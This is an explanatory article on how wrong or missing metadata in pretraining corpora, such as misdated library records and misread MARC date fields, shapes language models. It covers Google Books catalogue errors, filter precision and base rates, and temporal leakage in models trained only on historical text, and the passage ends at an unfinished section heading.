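# How metadata and annotation errors in pretraining data affect language models

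## What labels does a pretraining corpus carry, and how can a wrong one reach the model?

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text on which developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, style and much else. Later stages of training change how it responds to users, but they build on what it learned from the corpus.

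A pretraining corpus is too large for any team to read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a web collection that started from 245 billion pages. The finished corpus, which also includes code and PDF documents, holds 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model was trained on some of them more than once, for a total of 23.8 trillion. Developers therefore rely on metadata, which is information about a document other than its text, such as its source, date, language, licence or subject. They use these labels to decide what the model is trained on and how often, and sometimes they include the labels in the training data. Many labels are wrong, and the effect of a wrong one depends largely on how the developer used it.

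### What a document record holds

Corpus builders usually store each document as a record, with the text in one field and the labels in others. The record below is invented, but its fields resemble those in real corpora.

| Field | Value | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "The season opened with heavy rain, and the lower fields..." | |
| Source | University library, scanned volume 20417 | Library |
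| Date | 1887 | Library catalogue |
| Language | English (confidence 0.97) | Classifier |
| Licence | Public domain | Rights database |
| Topic | Agriculture | Classifier |
| Quality score | 3.4 out of 5 | Classifier |
| Safety flag | Not flagged | Classifier |

The source, date and licence are inherited labels, which came with the document from a library, website or dataset platform. They are also part of its provenance, the record of where the document came from, who made it and what anyone has done to it since. The corpus builders added the other four, which are generated labels. These usually come from another language model or from a classifier, a program that assigns a document to a category or gives it a score.

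Some corpus builders record where each label came from. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) did this in *Institutional Books 1.0*, a release of 983,004 scanned volumes from Harvard Library. Field names end in "src" if the data came with the collection, "gen" if the team produced it, and "ext" if it came from an outside service, in this case the HathiTrust digital library's rights database. Language appears twice, once from the catalogue and once from a program that examined the text, so a user can compare the two.

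Other corpora mix the two kinds of label in a single record. Each of the 35.8 million documents in *The German Commons* (2025) has a licence link and a subject area, plus computed scores for how much the text resembles German Wikipedia and how cleanly the scanning software transcribed it. *Common Corpus* (2025) draws on OpenAlex for its scientific papers. OpenAlex is a large open catalogue that lists a licence for each item, so any mistake in the catalogue can be copied into the corpus. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, gives every document in its FinePDFs corpus 23 columns, including several separate guesses at the language and four sets of quality scores.

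A generated label can depend on inherited ones. Only 43% of the volumes that Cargnelutti and colleagues examined had any subject heading in the catalogue. They trained a classifier on the headings they could map to broad topics, and it assigned a topic to 93% of the volumes. On 1,000 held-out records, it matched the catalogue-derived topic 97.8% of the time, but the researchers warn that this measures how well the classifier reproduces existing patterns of classification. If cataloguers habitually gave some kind of book the wrong subject heading, the classifier would have learned that error and extended it to books that had no heading.

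### Four routes from label to model

A label can affect the model only if developers use it to select data, weight data or condition the model, or if it is left in the training text by accident.

Selection means the developer keeps or drops a document because of its label. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an openly documented model, describes a long series of such decisions. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. It removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, applied rules about length, symbols and repetition, and then used a language classifier to keep only English pages. These steps cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. If the classifier mistook an English page for Dutch, the page was removed and the model never trained on it.

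Developers can use labels to weight documents, repeating some and including fewer of other kinds. This changes the training mixture, the proportions in which kinds of text appear in training. For *Olmo 3*, the team sorted its remaining web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, for a total of 480 groups. It then drew a curve for each topic that set how many times each tier would appear in training. In the team's example, the curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coarser scheme for one web corpus, with weights of 4, 1 and 0 for pages with high, medium and low scores. Under either scheme, a badly mistaken score can cause a page that should have been excluded to appear several times in training.

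The label that sets a document's weight can be a count of its duplicates rather than a judgement of its quality. *K2-V2* (2025) repeated web documents according to the number of duplicates found, with a weight of 3 for a page with a few copies and 10 for one with more than a thousand. The developers acknowledge that copying is only an indirect sign of quality, and a widely copied legal notice would also get a high weight. The most extreme cases probably do little damage, since pages with over a thousand copies make up less than 0.01% of the mixture.

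Selection and weighting change which text the model trains on, but they don't add the labels to that text. In metadata conditioning, the developer places the label next to the document's text, so the model trains on both. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers put a short readable string before each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) describes the same approach with news articles, each placed under its web address, country and continent, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) extends it to quality scores and topic labels.

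The arithmetic of training shows what a wrong label would do here. When the model has to predict the label and then the text, it learns two things at once, because

P(label, text) = P(label) × P(text | label).

The second factor is the probability of the text given the label. If the farm report in the invented record dates from 1921, and the developer trains the model on it under the heading "1887", the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the prose and facts of 1921 whenever it sees "1887". The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* later stopped scoring the model on the label tokens, which removes the first factor but not the second.

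The last route is through metadata that stays in the document as ordinary text. This happens often, without anyone deciding to include it, and the model learns the metadata like any other sentence. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly from the Harvard scans. In it they found ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes that modern libraries had added to the books. They also point to an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which can't have come from the original texts.

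Modern models also pick up such material. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) includes a control test on four books that came out after the models' training. The researchers gave each model a passage and measured how likely the model was to continue it word for word. They recovered no text unique to any of the books, but they recovered boilerplate and familiar quotations, including a Bible verse. The models must have learned these from other documents. Correcting a database field doesn't prevent this, because the stamp or notice is still in the text.

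### Four kinds of error

A missing label is the simplest error. On the data page of Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a corpus of educational web pages, the date column is empty, although the first document shown begins with "Updated March 2011". A developer who filters by date must either discard the documents with no date or keep them without checking when they were written.

A false label describes its document incorrectly. For example, Cargnelutti and colleagues found a volume catalogued as Latin whose text is about 61% French and 38% Latin, apparently because it prints a translation alongside the original.

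Some labels were correct when they were assigned but are now out of date. For example, the rights status of the Harvard volumes reflects what was known when HathiTrust determined it. If a book was in copyright then and has since entered the public domain, the record still lists it as in copyright until someone checks again.

The fourth kind is harder to spot, because the label is correct for its original purpose and the corpus builder misreads it. The standard date field in a library catalogue normally holds the year of publication for a single book, but for a journal or an annual report it holds the year the series began. The Library of Congress, in *008 (All Materials)* (2026), lists the codes that accompany the date and show how to interpret it, with separate values for continuing publications, reprints, questionable dates and unknown dates. Luo and colleagues used the date without making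 this distinction, so volumes from after 1913 could enter a corpus that was meant to stop there. The date field in a web corpus can be misread in a similar way, because it often records when a crawler fetched the page, which may be ten years after somebody wrote it.

A developer can find missing labels by counting blank fields, false language labels by using a program to compare them with the text, and outdated rights statuses by repeating the rights check. However, comparing the corpus with the catalogue won't reveal a misread date, because both give the same date.

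### Random and systematic error

Which documents are mislabeled matters more than how many. Random errors are unrelated to a document's content. Suppose a software fault erases the language field on one page in twenty at random, and the developer drops those pages. The corpus loses about 5% of each kind of document, such as recipes, court rulings and physics notes, so the model trains on slightly less of the same mixture.

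Systematic errors repeatedly affect the same kind of document, which changes the mixture of text in the corpus. Suppose technical pages make up 10% of a collection. A quality filter, meaning a rule or classifier that keeps documents judged useful for training and drops the rest, removes 80% of the technical pages but only 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 original pages, 20 technical ones and 810 others remain, so the technical share falls from 10% to 2.4%. Each document changes the model slightly during training, so errors that favour the same kind of text add up, whereas random errors largely cancel out.

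The 80% in this example is plausible. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran a standard set of web filters over the technical web pages that its own pipeline had kept. The filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens altogether, or 13% of the distinct tokens in the whole corpus. This is probably because common filters penalise pages with many symbols or few ordinary letters, which are typical of equations and program code. The measurement relies on Reflection's judgment that the pages were worth keeping. It also covers only the corpus, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that a model would be worse at mathematics without these pages.

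Random errors still do harm. They make the labels that a model reads less informative and therefore less useful to it. A model can also learn just as much from a dangerous document that a filter misses by chance as from one missed systematically.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Evaluating a filter involves three quantities. Precision is the share of flagged documents that truly belong to the category. Recall is the share of documents in the category that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of the whole corpus that truly belongs to the category, so it doesn't depend on the filter. People often overlook the base rate, though it can matter more than precision or recall.

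Take a corpus of one million documents and a filter with 98% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the category | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 98,000 | 980 |
| Missed | 2,000 | 20 |
| Harmless documents | 900,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 69% | 2% |

The filter is identical in both columns. Precision collapses in the second because there is so little to find, while the pool of harmless documents that can trigger a false alarm is larger than before. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

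precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

To reach even 50% precision at the lower base rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

This matters for safety filters, which remove material thought to give a model dangerous knowledge or harmful behaviour, because such material is probably rare in most web text. At a precision of 2%, a filter removes about 51 harmless documents for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends again on which harmless documents it removes. If the errors are random, the developer loses about 5% of the corpus, spread evenly across subjects, and may hardly notice, but if they are concentrated in microbiology textbooks and farm bulletins about pesticides, the model could miss much of a legitimate subject.

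Some filters for easier tasks raise far fewer false alarms. Reflection used two to clean its scanned PDFs. One detects pages where the transcription software got stuck in a loop, and the other detects blank or faded pages. Each wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages, but precision is 89.5% for the loop filter and 98.2% for the blank-page filter. Their recall differs only slightly, at 92.0% and 96.5%, so most of the difference in precision must come from the base rate. If "clean" covers every page outside the category, the formula implies that loops affect roughly 0.6% of pages and that roughly 3% are blank or faded.

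Recall is hard to measure when the category is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 documents contains about ten from the category, so each extra miss lowers the measured recall by about ten percentage points. Reflection had this problem with its loop detector, so it sampled more pages of the types and risk levels where loops were likely. It then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the results still represented the whole corpus.

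## How often are library and book-catalogue records wrong?

Scanned books usually enter a pretraining corpus with records that librarians, publishers or booksellers wrote for other purposes. Estimates of how many of these records are wrong range from about 7% to 36%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error, especially which date they thought a book should have.

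### The argument over Google Books

Google began scanning books in 2004, most of them from large research libraries. In 2009 the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, in *Google's Book Search*, called the result a disaster for scholars because of its metadata. He found Stephen King's *Christine* and a biography of Bob Dylan both dated 1899. A search for "Internet" in books dated before 1950 returned 527 results. A search for "Charles Dickens" in books dated before 1812, when he was born, returned 182 results, most of which referred to the novelist.

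Nunberg reported that of 66 books that mentioned a "candy bar" and were dated before 1920, 46 (70%) had the wrong date. He didn't think this rate was typical. Few books from before 1920 mention candy bars and many later ones do, so even a small share of misdated later books can outnumber the genuine early ones. Searches like this can therefore show that errors exist, but not how common they are.

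Nunberg had written of hundreds of thousands of wrong dates in Google Books. Jon Orwant, who managed its metadata team, replied that Google's metadata errors ran to millions, in a comment on *Serial improvement* (2009), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Google had collected over a trillion metadata fields from more than a hundred sources, which often conflicted. Four of the wrong dates on Nunberg's list had different causes. One came from a supplier's default year, one from a British union catalogue (a merged catalogue of several libraries) with conflicting dates in the same record, and one from a French union catalogue with the wrong year for a Henry James novel. The fourth came from a typing error at Google, which changed the date of *The Bonfire of the Vanities* from 1988 to 1888.

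Default years caused errors on a larger scale. A Brazilian supplier entered 1899 whenever it had no date, and it supplied records for books in every language, so about 250,000 books got that year. A supplier in New Jersey used 1905 in the same way. Google had dozens of other records that gave 1983 for *Christine*, but it also kept the record with a different year, because a rule against unusual dates would have hidden old books that share a title with a modern one. Orwant's remedy was to ignore 1899 only when it came from the Brazilian supplier. This no longer works once someone has merged the records and dropped the suppliers' names, because a default 1899 then looks the same as a real one.

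Nunberg blamed many of the other wrong dates on software that he believed was extracting dates from the scanned pages. Google had dated a 1901 history of bookplates to 1574, a year that appears on an Elizabethan bookplate shown at the front. It had dated an 1890 guidebook, *London of To-Day*, to 1774 because of an advertisement for a shirtmaker established in that year. Orwant, who was better placed to know, denied that software was responsible and wrote that people had entered every wrong date, probably someone at Google in these two cases. Either way, someone or something mistook a year printed near the front of the book for the year of publication. Harvard's catalogue had the right date for both books, so the errors arose after the books had left the library.

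Subject labels also had problems. Google used BISAC, a set of subject codes that the book trade designed for retailers, and guessed a code when no supplier had provided one. BISAC has 3,000 subheadings and the Library of Congress has 200,000, according to Nunberg's conference slides, *Google Books* (2009). He told Salon (2010) that BISAC has 20 subcategories for children's books about animals and only one for European poetry. Such categories suit a shop, which may have a single shelf of poetry, but not a research library.

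Orwant estimated that Google guessed the right code about 90% of the time. In one error, the program mapped the library heading "Names/US" to "Baby Names", which put a dictionary and a study of American English under "Family & Relationships". Another odd label came from a library cataloguer, who filed one edition of *Leaves of Grass* under "Counterfeits and Counterfeiting" because it was a pirated printing. That label is reasonable for the physical book, but a corpus builder who used it as a topic would classify Walt Whitman's poems as a work on forgery.

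Google corrected many of the errors that people reported, but *Do you feel lucky?* (Reisz, 2011) quotes Nunberg calling the changes "a drop in a greatly enlarged ocean". Language Log's *More Metadata Muddles on Google Books* (2014) describes a book that Amazon and AbeBooks misidentified in the same way as Google, which suggests that all three had bought the record from the same cataloguing firm. A corpus builder who checks one catalogue against another may therefore miss errors that both contain.

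### Two measurements

James and Weiss (2012), in *An Assessment of Google Books’ Metadata*, checked the author, title, publisher and year of publication in 400 randomly selected Google Books records. They found errors in 36% of the records, a rate they considered higher than one would expect in a typical library catalogue.

The 36% figure is the share of books with an error in at least one of four fields, though people sometimes quote it as if a third of the dates were wrong. If errors were equally common in each field and independent across fields, an error rate of about 11% per field would produce it, since 1 − 0.894⁴ ≈ 0.36. The figure leaves out subject codes, and it counts a slip in a publisher's name the same as a date that is wrong by a century.

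The better evidence on dates alone comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2010), which used Google's scans to chart how often words appeared in each year. Wrong dates would have directly distorted its results. In a sample of 100 books from the unfiltered collection, 27 had a date more than five years off. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 36%.

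Most of the errors involved volumes that contain several works. Journals were the worst, because many carried the date of their first issue. The researchers therefore tried to remove all serials, which are publications issued in instalments, such as journals and annual reports. Their filter looked for titles with phrases like "Journal of", and for author fields that were blank, listed too many names or contained words like "committee". A human checker then dated 1,000 of the remaining English books, five for each year from 1801 to 2000. For 5.8% of them, the checker's date differed from Google's by more than five years.

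The filter clearly helped, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Only the unfiltered sample included books from before 1800, where errors are more common. The checker could also see Google's date while deciding, which may have made the second rate look better than it was.

The filter achieved this improvement by removing 29.4% of the English books, nearly all because of the author field. It must have removed many official reports and committee proceedings, whether or not their dates were wrong. This is probably worthwhile for a study of word frequencies, but the developer of a language model might want those texts and would have to weigh systematic errors in dates against the systematic exclusion of such texts.

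Wrong dates also clustered in particular years, such as 1899, 1905 and the years in which long-running journals began. In Michel and colleagues' charts, these errors made words appear to surge in a single year. When the team selected fiction by its BISAC subject code, they also got scholarly books about fiction, and they left the fiction collection out of every analysis in the paper.

### What the date field holds

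Many libraries store their records in MARC, a format that divides a catalogue entry into numbered fields so that computers can exchange it. Field 008 has room for two four-digit years, Date 1 and Date 2, and a one-letter code that determines what they mean. The Library of Congress defines the codes that matter most for books and journals as follows.

| Kind of publication | Code | Date 1 | Date 2 |
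|---|---|---|---|
| Book with a single date | s | Year of publication | Blank |
| Book of uncertain date | q | Earliest possible year | Latest possible year |
| Reprint | r | Year of the reprint | Year of the original, if known |
| Book with a separate copyright date | t | Year of publication | Year of copyright |
| Set of volumes from several years | m | First year | Last year |
| Serial that still appears | c | Year it began | 9999 |
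| Serial that has ended | d | Year it began | Year it ended |

A program that copies Date 1 from every record gets the right year for most ordinary books. But if a journal ran from 1928 to 1941, the program assigns 1928 to every volume. For a reprint, it gets the year of the reprint. Cataloguers write "u" for each digit they don't know, so "19uu" means some year in the 1900s. Even a complete date under code s can be a guess, because the code also covers approximate and conjectural dates.

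HathiTrust, which holds many of Google's library scans, works out its own date from these fields to decide whether it can show a volume to the public. For most kinds of record, the rule it describes uses Date 2 if that is later than Date 1. The rule also changes every u to a 9, so a book dated "19uu" is given the date 1999.

These choices make sense for copyright. The California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights and Copyright Issues* lists the current thresholds, under which a book published in the United States before 1931 is open to everyone. If HathiTrust dates a book too late, the book stays closed until someone notices, but dating it too early may put a copyrighted work online.

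A small error in a catalogue record can keep a book closed to readers. California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights Assignment* (2018) mentions a book from 1912 that the system treated as in copyright because the date field contained a stray bracket, "1912]". If the year and country aren't in the expected place, the program can't determine the rights. The University of California says close to a million HathiTrust volumes have undetermined rights. It expects most to be in copyright but thinks a good number may not be.

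A corpus builder can easily end up with the rights date without realising it. HathiTrust's *Hathifiles Description*, the guide to its downloadable catalogue files, lists a "Publication Date" for each item, but the column is called "rights_date_used", and it holds 9999 where HathiTrust couldn't easily determine the year. A bias towards late dates is fairly safe for a corpus that must stop at a certain year, since it mostly excludes some old books. Copying Date 1 for serials has the opposite effect and lets in later volumes of old journals, which is the mistake made in building the corpus for *A Language Model from 1913*.

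### When the text is older than the book

A catalogue date can be correct for a particular copy but wrong for the text. HathiTrust has a 1920 copy of *Pride and Prejudice*, a reprint of a 1906 edition, although Jane Austen's novel first came out in 1813. Cataloguers describe the copy, so 1920 is correct, and a historian of typography would want that year too. But a corpus builder who uses catalogue dates to select English prose of the 1920s will get Austen's novel as well.

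In *Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library*, Bamman, Carney and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happens, using three samples of about 1,100 public-domain books each from HathiTrust. The uniform sample was random, the fiction sample was chosen at random from works that a program had identified as fiction, and the stratified sample had roughly equal numbers of books from each decade between 1750 and 1922.

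They then looked for an earlier edition of each book, mainly in a catalogue of nineteenth-century printing drawn from eight major libraries and in WorldCat, with its over 220 million book records. They also read the prefaces and edition notes of other scanned copies and, for difficult titles, consulted encyclopedias, bibliographies and old book reviews. If they found reasonable evidence of an earlier edition, they gave the book that edition's date.

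The researchers had to decide what counts as the same work. They dated a translation by the year of the translation, so an English version of the Roman author Aulus Gellius counts as a book of 1795. For a novel that first ran in a magazine, they used the year of its first complete printing. New prefaces or notes didn't change a book's date. They left out books to which they couldn't assign a single year, mostly collections of pieces from different years, and these collections made up about 20% of all the books they tried to date. They also left out abridgments, folk tales, books in other languages and volumes that were mainly music, tables or pictures. They then compared their dates for the remaining 2,706 books with the dates in the catalogue.

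| Sample | Books | Mean gap | 10 years or more | 25 years or more | 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 916 | 2.73 years | 7.1% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Fiction | 991 | 4.66 years | 10.3% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Stratified by decade | 799 | 5.09 years | 10.8% | 5.3% | 0.9% |

The large majority of books had little or no gap, but a minority with very large gaps raised the averages. Fiction probably does worse than the uniform sample because publishers keep reprinting popular novels.

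The true gaps are probably larger. When the researchers missed an earlier edition, they recorded no gap for the book. The collections they excluded also tend to be old text under a new date, such as the 1883 edition of Nathaniel Hawthorne's complete works, and an unfiltered corpus would include them.

Bamman and colleagues reduced date errors with a simple rule. They treated two records as the same work if the first 25 characters of the title and of the author's name matched, and gave every copy the earliest date in the group. They tested this on 500 books from each sample. Using this date instead of HathiTrust's own reduced the mean error from 3.12 to 2.36 years in the uniform sample, from 4.68 to 3.12 in fiction, and from 5.01 to 3.46 in the stratified sample.

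The rule can't recover a first edition's date if the library doesn't have that edition. HathiTrust's earliest copy of Austen's *Persuasion* is from 1863, 46 years after the novel was published. The rule also creates a risk for anyone who needs a strict date cutoff. If a 1920 edition of an 1813 novel has a new introduction, redating the volume to 1813 also redates the introduction.

A program that dated books from their words alone was much less accurate, with a mean error of 10.1 years in the uniform sample and 24.5 in the stratified one. Its predictions did follow when a book was written rather than when its story is set. It dated *A Tale of Two Cities*, which is set around 1794 and came out in 1859, to 1867. Such a program is too imprecise to replace the catalogue, but where its date differs from the catalogue's by a century, a person should probably check the record.

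For a reprint, HathiTrust takes the year from Date 1, which the Library of Congress defines as the year of the reprint, so HathiTrust normally ends up with the later year here too. Bamman and colleagues' description of HathiTrust as using the earlier of the two dates is therefore easy to misread.

### Harvard's million records

*Institutional Books 1.0* examines a single library's records more recently. Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable date in 729,604 of 1,075,899 records (67.81%), a set that included volumes they later left out of the public release. They used Date 1 where possible and Date 2 otherwise. They rejected dates that were blank, contained a letter or were 9999, and excluded all serials and any record whose cataloguer had not coded a date type.

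"Usable" means that a date passed these checks, but nobody compared it with a title page. A 1920 printing of Austen would pass because Date 1 for a reprint is a valid year. Many of the other 32.19% are correct as catalogue records. Michel and colleagues reported a known publication date for 95.1% of Google's 15 million scanned books. Harvard's cataloguers were probably not that much worse, since Google could fill gaps from more than a hundred sources and the Harvard team was stricter about what it accepted.

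Subject information was less complete. Only 43.35% of the volumes had a subject heading, and 9.88% had a genre. To train its topic classifier, the team used 86,830 different subject values that it could match to one of 20 top-level Library of Congress classes, such as law, medicine or music.

The classifier, a small language model, received only a short description of each book, with the title, author, year and language, plus a general note if the catalogue had one. Without the book's text to process, it takes little compute to run on a million volumes, but it depends on the catalogue, especially its titles. Titles can mislead, as when Google's own guesses put *Speculum*, a journal of medieval studies, under "Health & Fitness".

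The classifier's score of 97.8% measures its agreement with the catalogue. Because the two differ on only 2.2% of the test records, their shares of correct topics can differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. If the catalogue were right 90% of the time, the classifier would be right between 87.8% and 92.2% of the time. The test shows that the classifier is about as reliable as the catalogue on records like these, but not how reliable the catalogue is.

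The test used only volumes with a heading that the team could match to a broad class, but more than half the collection had no heading. The classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its own choice, averaged 0.991 on the test records. Across the whole collection, the average for each topic ranged from 0.82 for general works to 0.95 for medicine. These lower averages suggest that the untested volumes were probably harder to classify, although confidence isn't the same as accuracy. Librarians have not reviewed the assigned topics volume by volume, so the topics' error rate is unknown.

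## What does a model learn when documents carry the wrong date?

A misdated document rarely has a visible effect on an ordinary language model. If a report from 1921 enters the corpus under the year 1887, the model still learns the report's facts, most of which it also learns from correctly dated documents. The error shows up in a model whose developers tried to use only text from before a chosen year. If that model can describe a later event without guessing, later text got into its training data. Researchers call this temporal leakage.

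Several groups have recently built models with historical cutoffs. These models are useful for studying the language of a period and for testing forecasts, since a modern model that appears to predict the First World War was trained on text about it. Researchers can also use them to trace a date error from the catalogue to the model's answers.

### From a serial's first year to an answer about 1964

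Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a data cutoff of 1913. Its corpus has about 54 billion tokens, 98% of them from the Harvard scans.

The team filtered these scans by catalogue date, which for a serial is the year it began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume printed after the First World War passed the 1913 filter. The next stage of cleaning removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but did not check what events a page described. The volume therefore stayed in the corpus, which the model went through about 2.6 times.

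When asked what year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, TypewriterLM answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic on 27 November 1918. The team searched the corpus and found a passage on the new republic in *Mineral Resources*, which they call a "potential source". Their caution is justified, because the passage dates the declaration to 18 October 1918 and only the year matches the model's answer. The model may have garbled this passage or learned the year from another one.

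The other traced answer concerns an event half a century after the cutoff. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, but one of its volumes mentions both the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which makes that volume at least 52 years too late for the corpus. Given only the description "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA", the model supplied the year 1964 and added that the law had removed barriers to social services and schools. This answer came from the model's first version, and the second doesn't exactly reproduce it.

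In a third case, TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919. Luo and colleagues have not yet found the source of this leak, so misdated serials may not explain every leak.

The two traced cases connect a particular catalogue field to particular answers, which is stronger evidence than a count of wrong dates in a corpus. Part of the connection is still inferred, because the team doesn't report retraining the model without the two serials to see whether the answers disappeared.

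### How much later knowledge the models have

To look for leaks more systematically, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025. They dropped events whose description contained a year, then kept only the 1,744 that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, correctly identified and dated. They then gave each historical model the description of an event and prompted it for an explanation and a date.

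Gemini graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
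| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, base version | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No model recalled more than 0.1% of later events under the strict standard or 0.9% under the relaxed one. TypewriterLM was tested on 1,168 later events, so its 0.1% is a single event.

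These rates can understate leakage, because a model can reveal a leak only if it can recall what it was trained on. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it also got no earlier event strictly right, so its result is almost no evidence about its corpus. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. If its corpus had covered later events equally well, it might have recalled about 72 of them. It recalled one, so the leaked text must be much sparser than the legitimate text.

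The ratio is not a reliable estimate of how much text leaked. A fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can state it, so a few late volumes could have almost no effect on the score. Leaked text may also change a model in ways that questions about events would not detect. Luo and colleagues give the example of social values from after 1913, which are hard to test for because someone has to elicit and judge each response.

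They also measured surprisal, which doesn't depend on recall. A text's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unexpected text has high surprisal. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. For Llama 3.1, a modern model from Meta, surprisal stayed roughly flat from decade to decade. The rise in TypewriterLM's surprisal suggests that the filter worked for most of the corpus, although the researchers note that it can't rule out leakage.

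### Talkie-1930 and leaks with other causes

Talkie-1930 is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) includes the model's answer to a question about who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. The model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year.

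The text of their post attributes this knowledge to an earlier version of the model with 7 billion parameters, but the caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter version. Either way, the final model has a leak, because the developers also found that it could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Levine and colleagues say later text can get in through modern documents with faulty dates or old documents with later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. They don't trace the Roosevelt answer to a particular document, so it is weaker evidence about metadata than the TypewriterLM cases. They had also run a classifier that searched each document for anachronistic phrases, but they acknowledge that it was imperfect. Because it judged whole documents, it was probably least effective on old books with a few modern pages.

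Later knowledge can also enter a model through documents with correct dates. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription systems based on language models tend to insert modern facts into the text of old pages. They also used two of Anthropic's Claude models to train Talkie-1930 for conversation, and they acknowledge that this made some of its behaviour anachronistic.

It is hard to say how much of the leak came from the conversational training. In Luo and colleagues' event test, the relaxed score on later events rose from 0.3% before that stage to 0.9% after it. But the relaxed score on earlier events also rose, from 8.8% to 53.3%, so the training may have just made the model better at expressing what it had already learned. TypewriterLM's knowledge of later periods more likely came from the pretraining corpus, because its developers restricted training responses to words from a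 historical source passage and a short list of function words.

### A date field that flagged none of 40 suspect items

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) checked the documents' dates before training any models. The corpus holds about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Nearly all of it comes from the Internet Archive, a digital library that accepts uploads from institutions and the public. Kocur initially selected documents by the date in the Archive's catalogue.

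Most of the documents had come from Polish digital libraries. Kocur looked up the provenance of the other 3,978 and found 40 suspect items, none of which the date field had flagged. Thirteen were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The other 27 were community uploads with no rights statement.

Kocur removed the 13 scans but kept the uploads because the uploads' text passed every other test. The 27 are therefore doubtful and may not be errors. The finding also covers only the riskiest part of the corpus, so it doesn't give an error rate for the rest. For 98.6% of the library documents with a year in their identifier, that year matches the catalogue, though the two fields may share the same errors.

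Kocur found many more problems in the text itself. Before cleaning, the word "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents. Most other clues needed more care, because period texts can look modern. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and a loan agreement from 1908 ran until 1968. In one encyclopedia, the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. Kocur therefore excluded documents with the clearest markers, but acted on weaker ones only if the document contained several late years or some modern spelling. Including duplicates and a few other exclusions, Kocur removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the collection by size.

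Some later text remained in the corpus. Under 1% of the corpus comes from Wolne Lektury, an online library of transcribed literature that files works by literary period. The period doesn't show when a translation was made, or when an author filed under an earlier period wrote a late work. Eleven volumes of Proust got through this way, although the French originals appeared between 1919 and 1923 and the Polish translation in the late 1930s. Kocur found 90 documents from this source that are certainly too late, which make up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, which is an upper limit for this source.

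This residue had no obvious effect on the models. When Kocur prompted the largest, which has 349 million parameters, for the date the Berlin Wall fell, it wrote 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669. Its loss was also about 3.1 bits per byte higher on later vocabulary than on period vocabulary, while two modern Polish models had slightly lower loss on the later words.

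The vocabulary test was partly circular, because Kocur had used some of the same later words to filter the corpus. The result was almost the same on 14 new words, including the Polish for "penicillin" and "radar". Still, these are short tests of small models, and a question about the Berlin Wall would not show whether the corpus included a late translation of Proust.

### A surname read as a dynasty

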